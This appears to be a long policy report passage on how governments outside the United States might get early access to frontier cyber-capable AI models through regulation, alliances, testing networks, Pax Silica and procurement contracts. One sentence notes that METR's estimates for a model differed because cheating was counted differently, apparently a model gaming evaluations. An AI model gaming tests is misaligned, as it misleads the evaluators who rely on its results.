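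South Korea's financial guidance asks firms to immediately report any AI incident that has happened or may happen and that could spread through the financial system. This would cover warnings before any damage occurs, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no penalty.

Outside finance, India has told organisations to report AI-assisted attacks to its national cyber response agency within six hours, using an existing channel for cyber incidents. Reusing a channel is quick, but it usually still covers only the kinds of events it was built for. A model that behaves dangerously without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment may never be reported.

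After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, financial authorities mostly asked for information and access. Anthropic reportedly agreed in mid-May to brief the Financial Stability Board, according to Chatham House. Germany's central bank called for European access, and India's securities regulator set up a task force. British authorities' 2026 joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience relies on existing rules about firms' ability to keep operating through disruption. None of these steps obliged Anthropic to hand over a model. The briefing may have been the most useful step for countries outside Anthropic's programme, because the Board's members include finance ministries and central banks from many of them.

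### When a developer would rather comply than leave

A simple calculation shows why a demand from the EU may work when the same demand from a small country fails. A developer that cares only about money should accept a demand if:

**chance of exclusion × profit at stake > cost of compliance**

The figures below are invented for illustration, since developers do not publish their profits by country. Suppose a government demands two weeks of testing before each release. Complying costs the developer $10 million a year in staff time, delay and the risk of a leak. If the developer refuses, there is a 20% chance the government will bar it from the market for a year.

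| Market | Yearly profit at stake | Expected loss from refusing | Comply at a cost of $10m? | Comply if the home government's anger adds $100m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | $20m | $4m | No | No |
| Ten small countries with one shared test | $200m | $40m | Yes | No |
| One large market | $1bn | $200m | Yes | Yes |

The small country would have to make exclusion more than 50% likely before the developer gave in. That is hard because a ban would also take the model away from the country's hospitals and banks, and the developer knows this.

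Ten small countries acting together would need only a 5% chance, but they would have to agree on a single test. If each insisted on its own test, compliance would cost $100 million and the developer would refuse all ten. With these figures, the demand would also fail if the developer expected fewer than three of them to carry out the threat.

The last column adds $100 million for the cost of angering the home government. This could represent a 25% chance of losing $400 million through cancelled government contracts or delayed export permission. With this cost included, the ten small countries would have to make exclusion more than 55% likely to get the developer to comply. The developer would still comply with the large market's demands, unless angering the home government cost it more than $190 million.

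This cost is hard to estimate, but the White House's September request about British testers suggests that it is real. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the June exemptions also showed that Washington can restore access selectively to reward alignment. The cost could be close to zero when Washington does not mind a foreign test. If Washington formally bans one, the calculation no longer applies, because the developer could comply only by breaking American law.

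The profit at stake may also be smaller than it looks. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that computing power is so scarce that serving one customer often means not serving another. A developer that leaves a country can sell the same capacity elsewhere. If it recovered 80% of the lost profit this way, refusing the ten small countries would cost it an expected $8 million, and it would refuse even without pressure from Washington. The expected cost of refusing the large market would fall to $40 million, which would still justify paying $10 million to comply, but not the $110 million that compliance would cost if it angered the home government.

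A real developer also cares about its reputation and may want to help defenders, so it might accept an unprofitable demand. Anthropic let Canada's cyber agency into its programme without any such threat. The calculation is more useful for judging threats than for predicting what a company will do. It suggests that a small country acting alone should not expect a threat to achieve much. Korea's maximum fine of $20,300 would be too small to change any of these results.

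### Leicht's case against regulating foreign developers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that even large markets can do much. He is mainly addressing AI safety campaigners who want other countries' laws to change how American companies build their models. He accepts that such laws formally set conditions only for entering a market, but argues that they are in effect rules about development if a developer has to change how it builds a model to meet them.

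Leicht first argues that this no longer works. Laws with effects abroad work best when officials can negotiate them quietly and companies get used to complying before politicians take much notice. He thinks the EU's data protection law benefited from this, but AI is now too prominent and the US government is watching. If a European rule became very burdensome, a developer could ask the US government for help. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is effective, but he is unsure it achieves much more than California's law.

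Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American politicians can dismiss safety measures as European imports, and a country uses up its limited influence in Washington on rules that mainly benefit the rest of the world. Campaigners who ask for such rules lose credibility at home. He would rather they help their governments prepare defences against misuse and work on how their countries use AI.

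Events in 2026 support much of his first argument. Washington overrode developers' arrangements with foreign users in June, and by early December the EU had still not opened a formal case over the July break-ins. The Commission's handling of the break-ins will be a good test of his prediction that serious enforcement is unrealistic.

His second argument is weaker when a country's aim is to protect its own networks. A government that asks for a model's test results before its banks use the model is acting in its national interest, not trying to control American research. Schwab and colleagues add that most of the twenty jurisdictions already do roughly what Leicht recommends, since their rules mostly concern how people use AI. Such rules are also easier to enforce. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that national regulators have direct authority over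 the companies and users in their territory. It concludes that they could use 16 of the 20 technical controls it examined, including some that bind foreign developers selling there.

The best reply to Leicht is that even when regulation cannot change a release, it can get governments information and help them prepare better. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission early notice of the July break-ins, which is some evidence for this. The benefit was modest, and a small country might not have received the same notice.

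Researchers also disagree about whether one market's rules spread to others, and Schwab and colleagues describe both sides. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans better documents, so other countries usually gain little from EU rules. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would be too expensive. Iradukunda is probably right about safeguards built into a model during training, while Christoph is right about reports and test results. Early access is more like a report, because a developer can give a model to only one government's testers. A small country therefore cannot count on benefiting from the EU's access.

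A country with a small market could still make use of the EU's regulatory power. Schwab and colleagues suggest that it could keep its own records of serious AI incidents and share them with the EU's AI Office. If a Kenyan or Chilean agency found a dangerous fault in a model, it could then get a regulator that can impose substantial penalties to investigate. However, the AI Office would choose which reports to pursue, and it is already short-staffed.

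## Alliances, testing networks and supply-chain agreements

A government that can't pressure a developer or test a model itself may have allies who can. Britain tests many American models before release, and the US government often sees them even earlier. But in 2026 alliances mostly gave their members shared testing methods and general guidance. Countries that received a restricted model generally got it from the developer.

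### The model, the test results or a warning

An ally can ask for the model itself, for the results of someone else's tests, or for advance warning of software flaws the model has found. With the model, its staff can run tests or search government systems for flaws, if they have the skills. Test results would help it judge how dangerous the model is and how urgently to prepare. A warning about a particular flaw would let a hospital, for example, take a vulnerable server offline before attackers knew about the flaw. For most countries the warning is probably the most valuable of the three, because they can act on it without any expertise in AI.

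A tester normally needs the developer's permission to pass on an unreleased model or confidential results. A flaw in someone else's software is less of a commercial secret, but leaking it does a lot of damage, as the PHP episode showed.

| What the ally wants | Who has supplied it | How reliable the supply is |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developers, through their own programmes and agreements | Poor in a crisis, because Washington can cut off foreigners overnight |
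| Test results | AISI, in published reports; CAISSI, until it stopped publishing | Fairly good for general findings, poor for details that would help an attacker |
| Warning of flaws | Developers, security firms and software maintainers | Unpredictable; OpenAI brought unnamed "international partners" into the PHP repair |

None of these suppliers is an alliance. Being an ally may make them more willing to share, but they can still refuse.

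### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum for government bodies that test AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it a year later at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measuring what AI systems can do.

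Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran their first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. They tested a model, documented how they did it, and compared how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and AISI's Inspect, to see how well the tools worked together. The network's published findings are about testing methods, so a government would not have learned much about the model from them.

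In February 2025, members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). This matters to a country like Kenya because safeguards that work in English may be weaker in a language the developer tested less.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the closest to a cyber agency's concerns. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).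 This gave the office some practice a year before it gained its legal powers. But UK AISI says the aim was to make agent testing better and more consistent, and the exercise came nine months before Mythos Preview.

The United States belongs to the Network but is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. Those exercises therefore seem to have given other members little practice working with the testers who see American models first.

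### What members get from the Network

By the end of 2025, members had agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and check transcripts for signs that something went wrong. In 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and keeping proper logs.

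Agreeing on testing methods makes one country's results more useful to another. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed enormously because METR counted cheating differently in each.

France's institute has published advice that suits a small testing body, such as a team with three days to test one model. It recommends that testers first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

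Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, though it would withhold sensitive cyber datasets and details of how to bypass safeguards. This is sensible for public reports, but a government that wanted the withheld material would need a private agreement with the tester and probably the developer's consent.

Membership in the Network does not seem to bring pre-release access. The Network describes itself as a place to improve measurement, and Narayan told MPs in July that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access, although the Network has other members. Members that want to test a new model still have to negotiate with the developer.

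Chatham House would like the Network to do more in a crisis, including sharing information about threats and supporting teams that can respond across borders, but acknowledges that the members did not design the Network for political action. An institute that tests models may also lack the authority to order a power company to disconnect a system, so national cyber agencies would have to take part.

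### Intelligence and military channels

Close intelligence partners should be well placed to hear about dangerous flaws, because they already exchange secrets and America's NSA decides which models the June executive order covers. Little is publicly known about what the Five Eyes countries tell each other about unreleased models, and there is no report that they have received one as an alliance. Chatham House notes that cyber and intelligence agencies from different countries publish joint guidance, but publication gives the partners no head start.

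They may share much more in private. An agency that passed on a warning about an unpatched flaw would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way. The evidence about models is stronger, and the White House's September request to delay British tests is discouraging.

An intelligence agency can also have a motive to delay a warning. Leicht speculates in *Cut Off* that an agency with a store of secret software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could use those flaws before they were patched. The agency would presumably still warn a close ally of a flaw that threatened the ally's hospitals. But an ally should not assume that it will hear about every flaw the NSA knows of.

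There is slightly more evidence about NATO. An unconfirmed report said it received Mythos Preview in June, and in November *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, listed a partnership between OpenAI and NATO. Neither shows that NATO sees models before their release, and the partnership could cover anything from office software to help with cyber defence. Even if NATO does get early access, it would probably use a model first on its own networks. A member state would then benefit only if NATO found a flaw in software they both use and told that state about it.

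### Pax Silica

Some countries hope to get access to AI models by offering something the American AI industry needs. The main forum for this is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other accounts list nine or eleven, probably because they include countries that signed soon afterwards.

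Ten more signed the Pax Silica declaration in the week of a summit in Washington in late June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Chile's ambassador signed the next day. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) put the total at 24 and listed Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece and Kazakhstan among the members. By August there were 25 members.

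Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Some reports, such as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), mistakenly treat all 35 as members of Pax Silica. The joint statement supports light regulation, joint research and investment in data centres. The signatories say they intend to expand access to computing power and encourage innovation in trusted models, but they do not promise each other access to any model, before or after its release.

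In *Conscious Dependence*, a paper for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, Amigo (2026) describes the idea behind the original declaration as "market access for all, frontier access for allies". By this he means preferential access to advanced chips and computing power. These would help a country run or train models, but they would not help its cyber agency examine the next model like Mythos.

### What members contribute and what they have received

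Pax Silica's members contribute very different things. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists many of these contributions and reports that at least three members have committed sovereign wealth fund money. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, welcomed Norway for its huge fund and its minerals, according to GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*. The table lists these contributions alongside the access each country had, or reportedly had, by the end of June 2026.

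| Member | What it brings | Early or restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Chip manufacturing | Mythos Preview for its cyber agency; OpenAI's Trusted Access for the government |
| Japan | Chip manufacturing | OpenAI's Trusted Access for the government; Mythos Preview reported |
| Australia | Critical minerals | OpenAI's Trusted Access for the government; Mythos Preview reported |
| Britain | Chip design | Pre-release tests by AISI; Mythos Preview reported for others |
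| Israel | Chip design | GPT-5.5 for one security company, through OpenAI's partner programme |
| India | Engineers, mineral processing | Mythos Preview reported |
| Singapore | Connections between Asian networks | Not on the June lists; said in May that it had no direct access |
| Norway | Investment capital, minerals | Not on the June lists |
| Chile | Copper and lithium | Not on the June lists |

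There is no sign that countries received any of this access in return for joining. It came through the companies' own programmes, mostly before the June summit. Singapore, a founding member, still had no access in May. Canada's cyber agency had Mythos Preview more than three weeks before the summit, although Canada is not on The National's incomplete list of members. The pattern fits Anthropic's stated interest in widely used software and infrastructure better than the US government's interest in minerals.

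Amigo complains, correctly, that the export-control order of 12 June made no exception for Pax Silica members and that the alliance contains no commitment to stable access. But he mistakenly places the order after Chile joined. Chile joined two weeks after the order, so it knew that membership had not protected Japan or Britain. It may have valued the investment and trade more than access to models.

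Amigo wants Pax Silica to adopt clauses on continuity of access and advance notice of any suspension. He also wants Chile to negotiate its own guarantees with Washington, with timelines and a way to complain. Advance notice is the more realistic request, because the United States could grant it without giving up the power to suspend a model. But Anthropic had only a few hours' notice in June, and American officials would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, which are the cases Chile is worried about.

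Membership may also come with conditions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that the US government drafted a letter in August telling the signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. This would not ban them from using Chinese models, but it suggests that Washington could ask for more loyalty later without offering models in return.

In November the United States tried to turn the initiative into a broader economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "super intelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar,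 Singapore, South Korea and the UAE.

The declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which is vague, though members can quote it. Members also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience. A member that wants early warning of flaws should probably raise it in that group, since a few officials could agree on a list of contacts without having to decide who may use a model.

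### Whether a country could withhold equipment or memory

A few allies make things that American developers would struggle to replace. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Netherlands and Japan lead in chipmaking equipment, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's computer memory. In theory, any of these countries could threaten to stop exports unless it got access to a model.

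Such a threat would be hard to make believable. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, factories would keep using their existing ones, and the shortage of chips would take months or years to reach an American developer, whereas early access is worth most in the first few weeks. Withholding memory would hurt sooner, because new AI servers need it, but Samsung and SK Hynix would lose sales to some of their biggest customers. South Korea would also be in a dispute with the United States, which helps defend it.

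In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht says that no other country is close enough to the United States in building data centres or producing chips to give the Trump administration second thoughts. This may understate the leverage of the Netherlands, which comes from its chipmaking machines rather than the number of chips it produces. But the United States could retaliate, for example by withholding its models and chip designs, and probably would if openly threatened.

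So far, the United States has mostly been the one applying pressure. During the Biden administration, American officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan hard to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (2025). Those requests could give the two countries a milder form of leverage. The next time the United States wants tighter controls, the Dutch government could ask in return for its cyber agency to become a trusted partner. Refusing a request is cheaper and less hostile than breaking off trade. Negotiations would still be slow, so this approach would suit a country seeking a permanent place on the list better than one that urgently needs a particular model.

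### Offering data-centre sites and energy

In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes that an ally offer American companies good sites and cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centres in exchange for a contractual promise always to supply it with frontier AI. If a company broke the promise, the ally could cut off the power and leave the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If the US government ordered the company to break the promise, American technology firms with money at stake would lobby against the order.

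A contractual penalty is more promising than an export threat because it falls on the company that made the promise. A short suspension would still be hard to prevent. If a data centre earned $2 billion a year, eighteen days without power, the length of the June controls, would cost its owner about $100 million. That might be enough to make the owner complain, but probably not to make it defy a national security order. Cutting the power could also hurt the host country's own businesses if they use the data centre.

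The contract would need to specify when access begins, because a promise to supply "frontier AI" could mean a model on the day of its general release, which would be too late for preparing defences. If the company that owns the data centre doesn't train the model, the developer would have to sign too. Developers will also worry about theft if their models run in poorly protected data centres abroad, so Leicht advises countries that want such deals to improve security first.

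Chatham House is sceptical that building AI infrastructure does much for cyber defence. A country could host an enormous data centre and still have unpatched hospital servers. The best reply is that the data centre is meant to secure access to AI models, with the defensive work to follow. This requires the country to fund both the data centre and the defensive work.

Leicht became less confident in mutual dependence after the June order, though he still considers it the best option. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) concludes that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration, and he thinks officials gave no serious thought to the effects on allies. If so, even a country with a lot of leverage could have been cut off, because officials weren't considering that leverage.

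### Attempts to get a say in American decisions

The EU responded to the June order by asking for a more permanent arrangement. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives that Europe and the United States used each other's technology and shared an interest in safe access to the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The leaders of the EU, France, Germany and Italy also raised the idea of a "trusted partners" mechanism with Trump. Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială devine o armă geopolitică* describes it as a way to guarantee continued access to models that can find critical software flaws. The summit produced no conclusive result on the idea.

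By early July, EU officials were in the United States to settle the scope, frequency and level of a technology dialogue, which Axios expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesperson said that EU laws were not up for negotiation, which rules out the concession Washington would probably most like. The EU could still offer secure testing facilities, investment or help with export controls. But the dialogue is unlikely to produce access quickly, because its basic terms were still being settled in July. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 in September came from talks with Anthropic.

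The United Arab Emirates wants to be involved when the United States decides on restrictions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. Such a role would be more useful than access to one model because it could give a partner notice of restrictions and a chance to object.

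The UAE has also tried to address an American worry by proposing a system to show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News. Other countries could likewise ask what worries American officials about sharing a model and offer to fix it. Helberg said in June that the United States was managing releases carefully partly to protect friends and partners from attack, The National reported. An ally could reply that warning its cyber agency first would protect it better.

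### International rules and Britain's G20 pact

Other countries are trying to write rules together, although Trump opposes global regulation. In September, Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international AI safety body, which 20 more countries signed and the EU offered to support, according to ПульсХаб. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and called for national safety institutes to work more closely together. Membership in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, has not stopped Finland and Norway from backing rules that Washington dislikes.

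Britain has the most prominent plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies from Trump in December 2026 and wants leaders to agree an AI pact in Manchester in November 2027. According to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr, his four principles are human control of AI, transparency about developers' discoveries, independent checks on how developers manage risks, and making the most of the technology's benefits.

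The transparency principle could matter most for early warning. If developers had to tell G20 governments when a model reached a new level of cyber ability, those governments could start preparing before its release. The independent checks might produce test results that allies could share. Neither principle guarantees access to a model, which may make both easier for the US government to accept.

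The principles still lack detail, and Burnham's team was reportedly working on them over the weekend before he presented them to MPs on 30 November. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a lot of work, and an unnamed Labour MP said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Some people in government favour starting with technical standards that companies would largely police themselves, then seeking a formal agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

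Burnham's summit takes place in November 2027, which he told MPs would be too late to agree safeguards. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, said that officials usually shape a summit's agenda at meetings in December or January and in March. A government that wants early warning in the pact should therefore make its case by March 2027, ideally with others, since a joint demand is easier for developers to meet than many separate ones.

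### Whether close alignment is worth it

On 3 June, nine days before the export-control order, Chatham House warned that siding with a superpower would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It set out two options for middle powers. They could align with the United States or China, offering AI companies data, energy or special treatment in return for access, or they could coordinate with each other, sharing information about threats and negotiating with developers as a group. Chatham House prefers coordination but accepts that the next model comparable to Mythos will probably come from one of the two superpowers.

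The order soon supported the warning, as alliances made no visible difference to who lost access or who got it back first. RUSI adds that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security channels, where an ally may not know which criteria it has to meet.

Britain regained its access to new models in October after ministers lobbied Washington, which is the best evidence that alignment with the United States helps. A country with fewer contacts there might have waited longer, though it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered. If Leicht is right that officials overlooked allies in June, good contacts could also prevent some future mistakes. They would help less with a deliberate policy such as the September request.

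Some Americans also argue that their country gains from being a reliable supplier. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) calls for an allied set of AI technology with common standards and shared institutions, on the grounds that American strength grows with its allies. The commission behind it included executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in selling to those allies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of being cut off may turn to Chinese AI. Washington therefore has a self-interested reason to offer allies better terms, though it already knew this when it acted in June.

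Belfield proposed much deeper alignment in 2024, with the United States and its allies developing frontier AI together in a public-private project. As partners, the allies would not have to ask for access to the project's models. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, and American policy in 2026 moved towards tighter national control.

Coordination costs less and does not need Washington's approval. Chatham House cites two major cyberattacks from 2017, the first of which disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. During these attacks, countries needed trusted technical advice and contacts abroad. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels to provide these, and a country could use them without having a frontier model.

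A group of countries can find out what a model can do only if at least one member, probably Britain, has access to it and is free to tell the others. The more widely Britain shared what it learned, the more reason developers and the White House would have to restrict Britain's access again. So a coordination scheme would probably have to stick to short warnings about what to fix and by when, leaving out how the model found the flaw.

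Countries can combine these approaches. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia all belong to both Pax Silica and the International Network. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and build around the gaps. Cohere wants to sell products that fill those gaps, but the description does fit many governments. A small country could reasonably join Pax Silica for the trade and investment while asking its neighbours and AISI for warnings. It should be more careful about giving up a mine, a power supply or its freedom to regulate in return for access that Washington has not put in writing.

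## Procurement and alternative suppliers

Most governments already buy AI for tax offices, schools or hospitals, and they could ask for early access in the same contracts. This would require no new law or treaty, and a developer that wants the sale has a reason to consider the request. So far, governments have mostly obtained discounts, training and help with adoption. The announced terms of the deals in Singapore, Chile and Abu Dhabi do not include access to any model before its general release.

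### What a buyer can offer

The simplest thing a government can offer a developer is money, but it would have to spend a lot to become an important customer. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40% discount for American public bodies, from federal agencies to local councils, and estimated that it would save them $1 billion. That implies they would pay $1.5 billion for usage worth $2.5 billion at list prices. Few other governments could promise to spend that much.

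A small country may do better as a showcase for a developer's models. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in its use of Anthropic's Claude models relative to population, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. A national cyber agency could offer more specific evidence by publishing how many security flaws it fixed in the country's hospitals with a new model and how long the work took. Developers like to show such results to other customers.

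A government can also promise to rent computing capacity for several years, which helps a developer or its partners finance a data centre.

A government should ask for early access before choosing a supplier. It could combine its ministries' demand in one tender and award, say, 15 of 100 points for early access, so that developers compete on this as well as on price. Competition between developers already helped the EU in May, when OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still holding back. Once a government has signed a contract and built its services around one model, switching is expensive, so the developer has less reason to agree to early access. A short contract, or a right to leave if the developer breaks its early-access terms, would preserve some of the government's influence.

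### Contract terms and what an export order does to them

Five terms would be especially useful for cyber defence. An American export order like the one in June would defeat some of them completely.

| Term | What the contract should specify | Effect of an order like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation window | Working days of testing before general release, and which version the testers get | Defeats it |
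| Same-day access with US federal customers | The same models and cyber permissions, on the same date | Defeats it |
| Notice before withdrawal | A fixed period for commercial withdrawals, and immediate word of any government order | Defeats the fixed period; immediate word probably survives |
| Shared vulnerability findings | A deadline for telling the national cyber agency about flaws in the country's systems | Probably survives |
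| Continuity of service | A replacement model, help with switching and a refund | Defeats access to the banned model; the rest may survive |

The first term needs careful wording because contracts often call for tests before "deployment", which can mean before the government starts using the model. A government can arrange that itself by delaying its own use, but criminals may have the model by then. To get a head start, it needs access before general release.

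Same-day access has a similar problem. A clause that covers only what American agencies buy could leave a foreign government waiting until general release, because the early access the US government gets under the June executive order is not a purchase. The clause would have to mention trusted partners as well.

The American contracts are a useful benchmark. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that American agencies pay half price to use OpenAI's models, with no minimum spend, and get some access to its Daybreak cybersecurity programme. Another government could ask for the same Daybreak access, even if it had to pay more.

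Five Eyes countries such as Britain and Canada could also reasonably ask Anthropic to guarantee them access to its tools in a contract. Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said the company wanted the US government and its "five eye community" to have all its tools, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. This was a goal rather than a promise, and at about the same time Anthropic left British testers out of the launch of Mythos 5.1.

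A promise to share findings is the contract term most likely to survive an export order. The June letter suspended access to two models but did not cover warnings about other people's software, so a developer could probably still tell a foreign hospital about a flaw. A broader order might prevent that. Flaws in another customer's systems would remain confidential unless that customer agreed to share them.

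Continuity is harder to guarantee, since commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier from doing something the law forbids. A buyer can still ask the developer to agree that, if it cannot legally supply a model, it will refund the fee and pay for the move to a replacement. The money would at least help a ministry reconnect its systems.

Running a model inside the country could keep sensitive data there, but it does not guarantee continued access. Anthropic told The Business Times that it was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a local data centre would not have kept Fable 5 available to them.

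### What governments have actually agreed

Singapore's government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 14 October that covers testing, economic research and the use of AI in business and government. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, told The Business Times that the agreement does not give Singapore priority access to frontier models before their commercial release.

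Singapore still gained something for its cyber defences. Anthropic trained government and civil-society experts to evaluate models, a skill that would be useful if Singapore later negotiated a testing window. Sellitto also said the company would share information about AI incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", but this promise has no deadline and Anthropic decides what is responsible.

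Chile's 17 November memorandum with OpenAI is part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments. OpenAI will support AI adoption in public administration, train civil servants and help local start-ups. The memorandum does not commit Chile to invest or buy anything, and it leaves access to technology for separate agreements. Chile therefore gave up little, but it also has no contract that it could refuse to renew unless OpenAI granted early access.

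The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes agreements involving Abu Dhabi's government, the state oil company ADNOC and the sovereign investor Mubadala. One is a five-year pact between OpenAI and Inception42, part of the Emirati technology group G42, to expand the use of AI across the UAE. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models on computers in the country. The government's project is still a single pilot that helps officials check food imports against the rules.

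Abu Dhabi could offer OpenAI revenue, energy and a prominent example for other governments, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it for setting a "bold, global standard". Yet neither side has announced that Abu Dhabi received pre-release access. A confidential clause could still provide it, since governments rarely publish such contracts in full.

| Buyer and supplier | What the buyer paid or offered | What it received | Pre-release access in the published terms? |
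|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Anthropic | Cooperation on testing and adoption; no price reported | Joint testing work, training, incident information | No, and Anthropic said so |
| Chile and OpenAI | No commitment to buy or invest | Help with adoption, skills and start-ups | No |
| Abu Dhabi and OpenAI | State companies as customers, a five-year pact; no price reported | Models for ADNOC and Mubadala, a government pilot | No |
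| US public bodies and Anthropic | Payment for use, no minimum | 40% discount, help with adoption | No |
| US public bodies and OpenAI | Payment for use, no minimum | Half-price use, some Daybreak access | No |

Even the American purchasing agreements do not mention early access. Governments that have it got it through testing arrangements or defensive programmes. Developers seem to treat early access as a security matter, separate from sales. A buyer should therefore include its cyber agency in the negotiations, because a purchasing department that asks only for a better price will probably not get early access.

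### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also helps its companies sell abroad, which gives foreign buyers a way to negotiate with Washington and a developer at the same time. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order, and officials now call it the American SI Exports Program. In April the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* asked groups of companies to assemble export packages, each of which had to include hardware, data services, models, security and applications.

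Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies. American diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of the packages, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen packages get faster export-control reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and officials' help in dealing with foreign governments. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection does not in itself bring a sale.

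A foreign buyer would still pay for its package, possibly with American loans, but it might get its equipment sooner and receive some help using it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also promised volunteer technical staff, new financing through the World Bank and other bodies, and a place for partner countries' own AI companies in the packages. The announced benefits do not include access to models before general release or protection from another export order. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the programme, signed the June order.

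OpenAI leads at least one of the groups, and the programme supports OpenAI's agreement with Chile. That agreement is modest and came a day after the November selection, so it is too early to say how much the programme can add to an ordinary contract.

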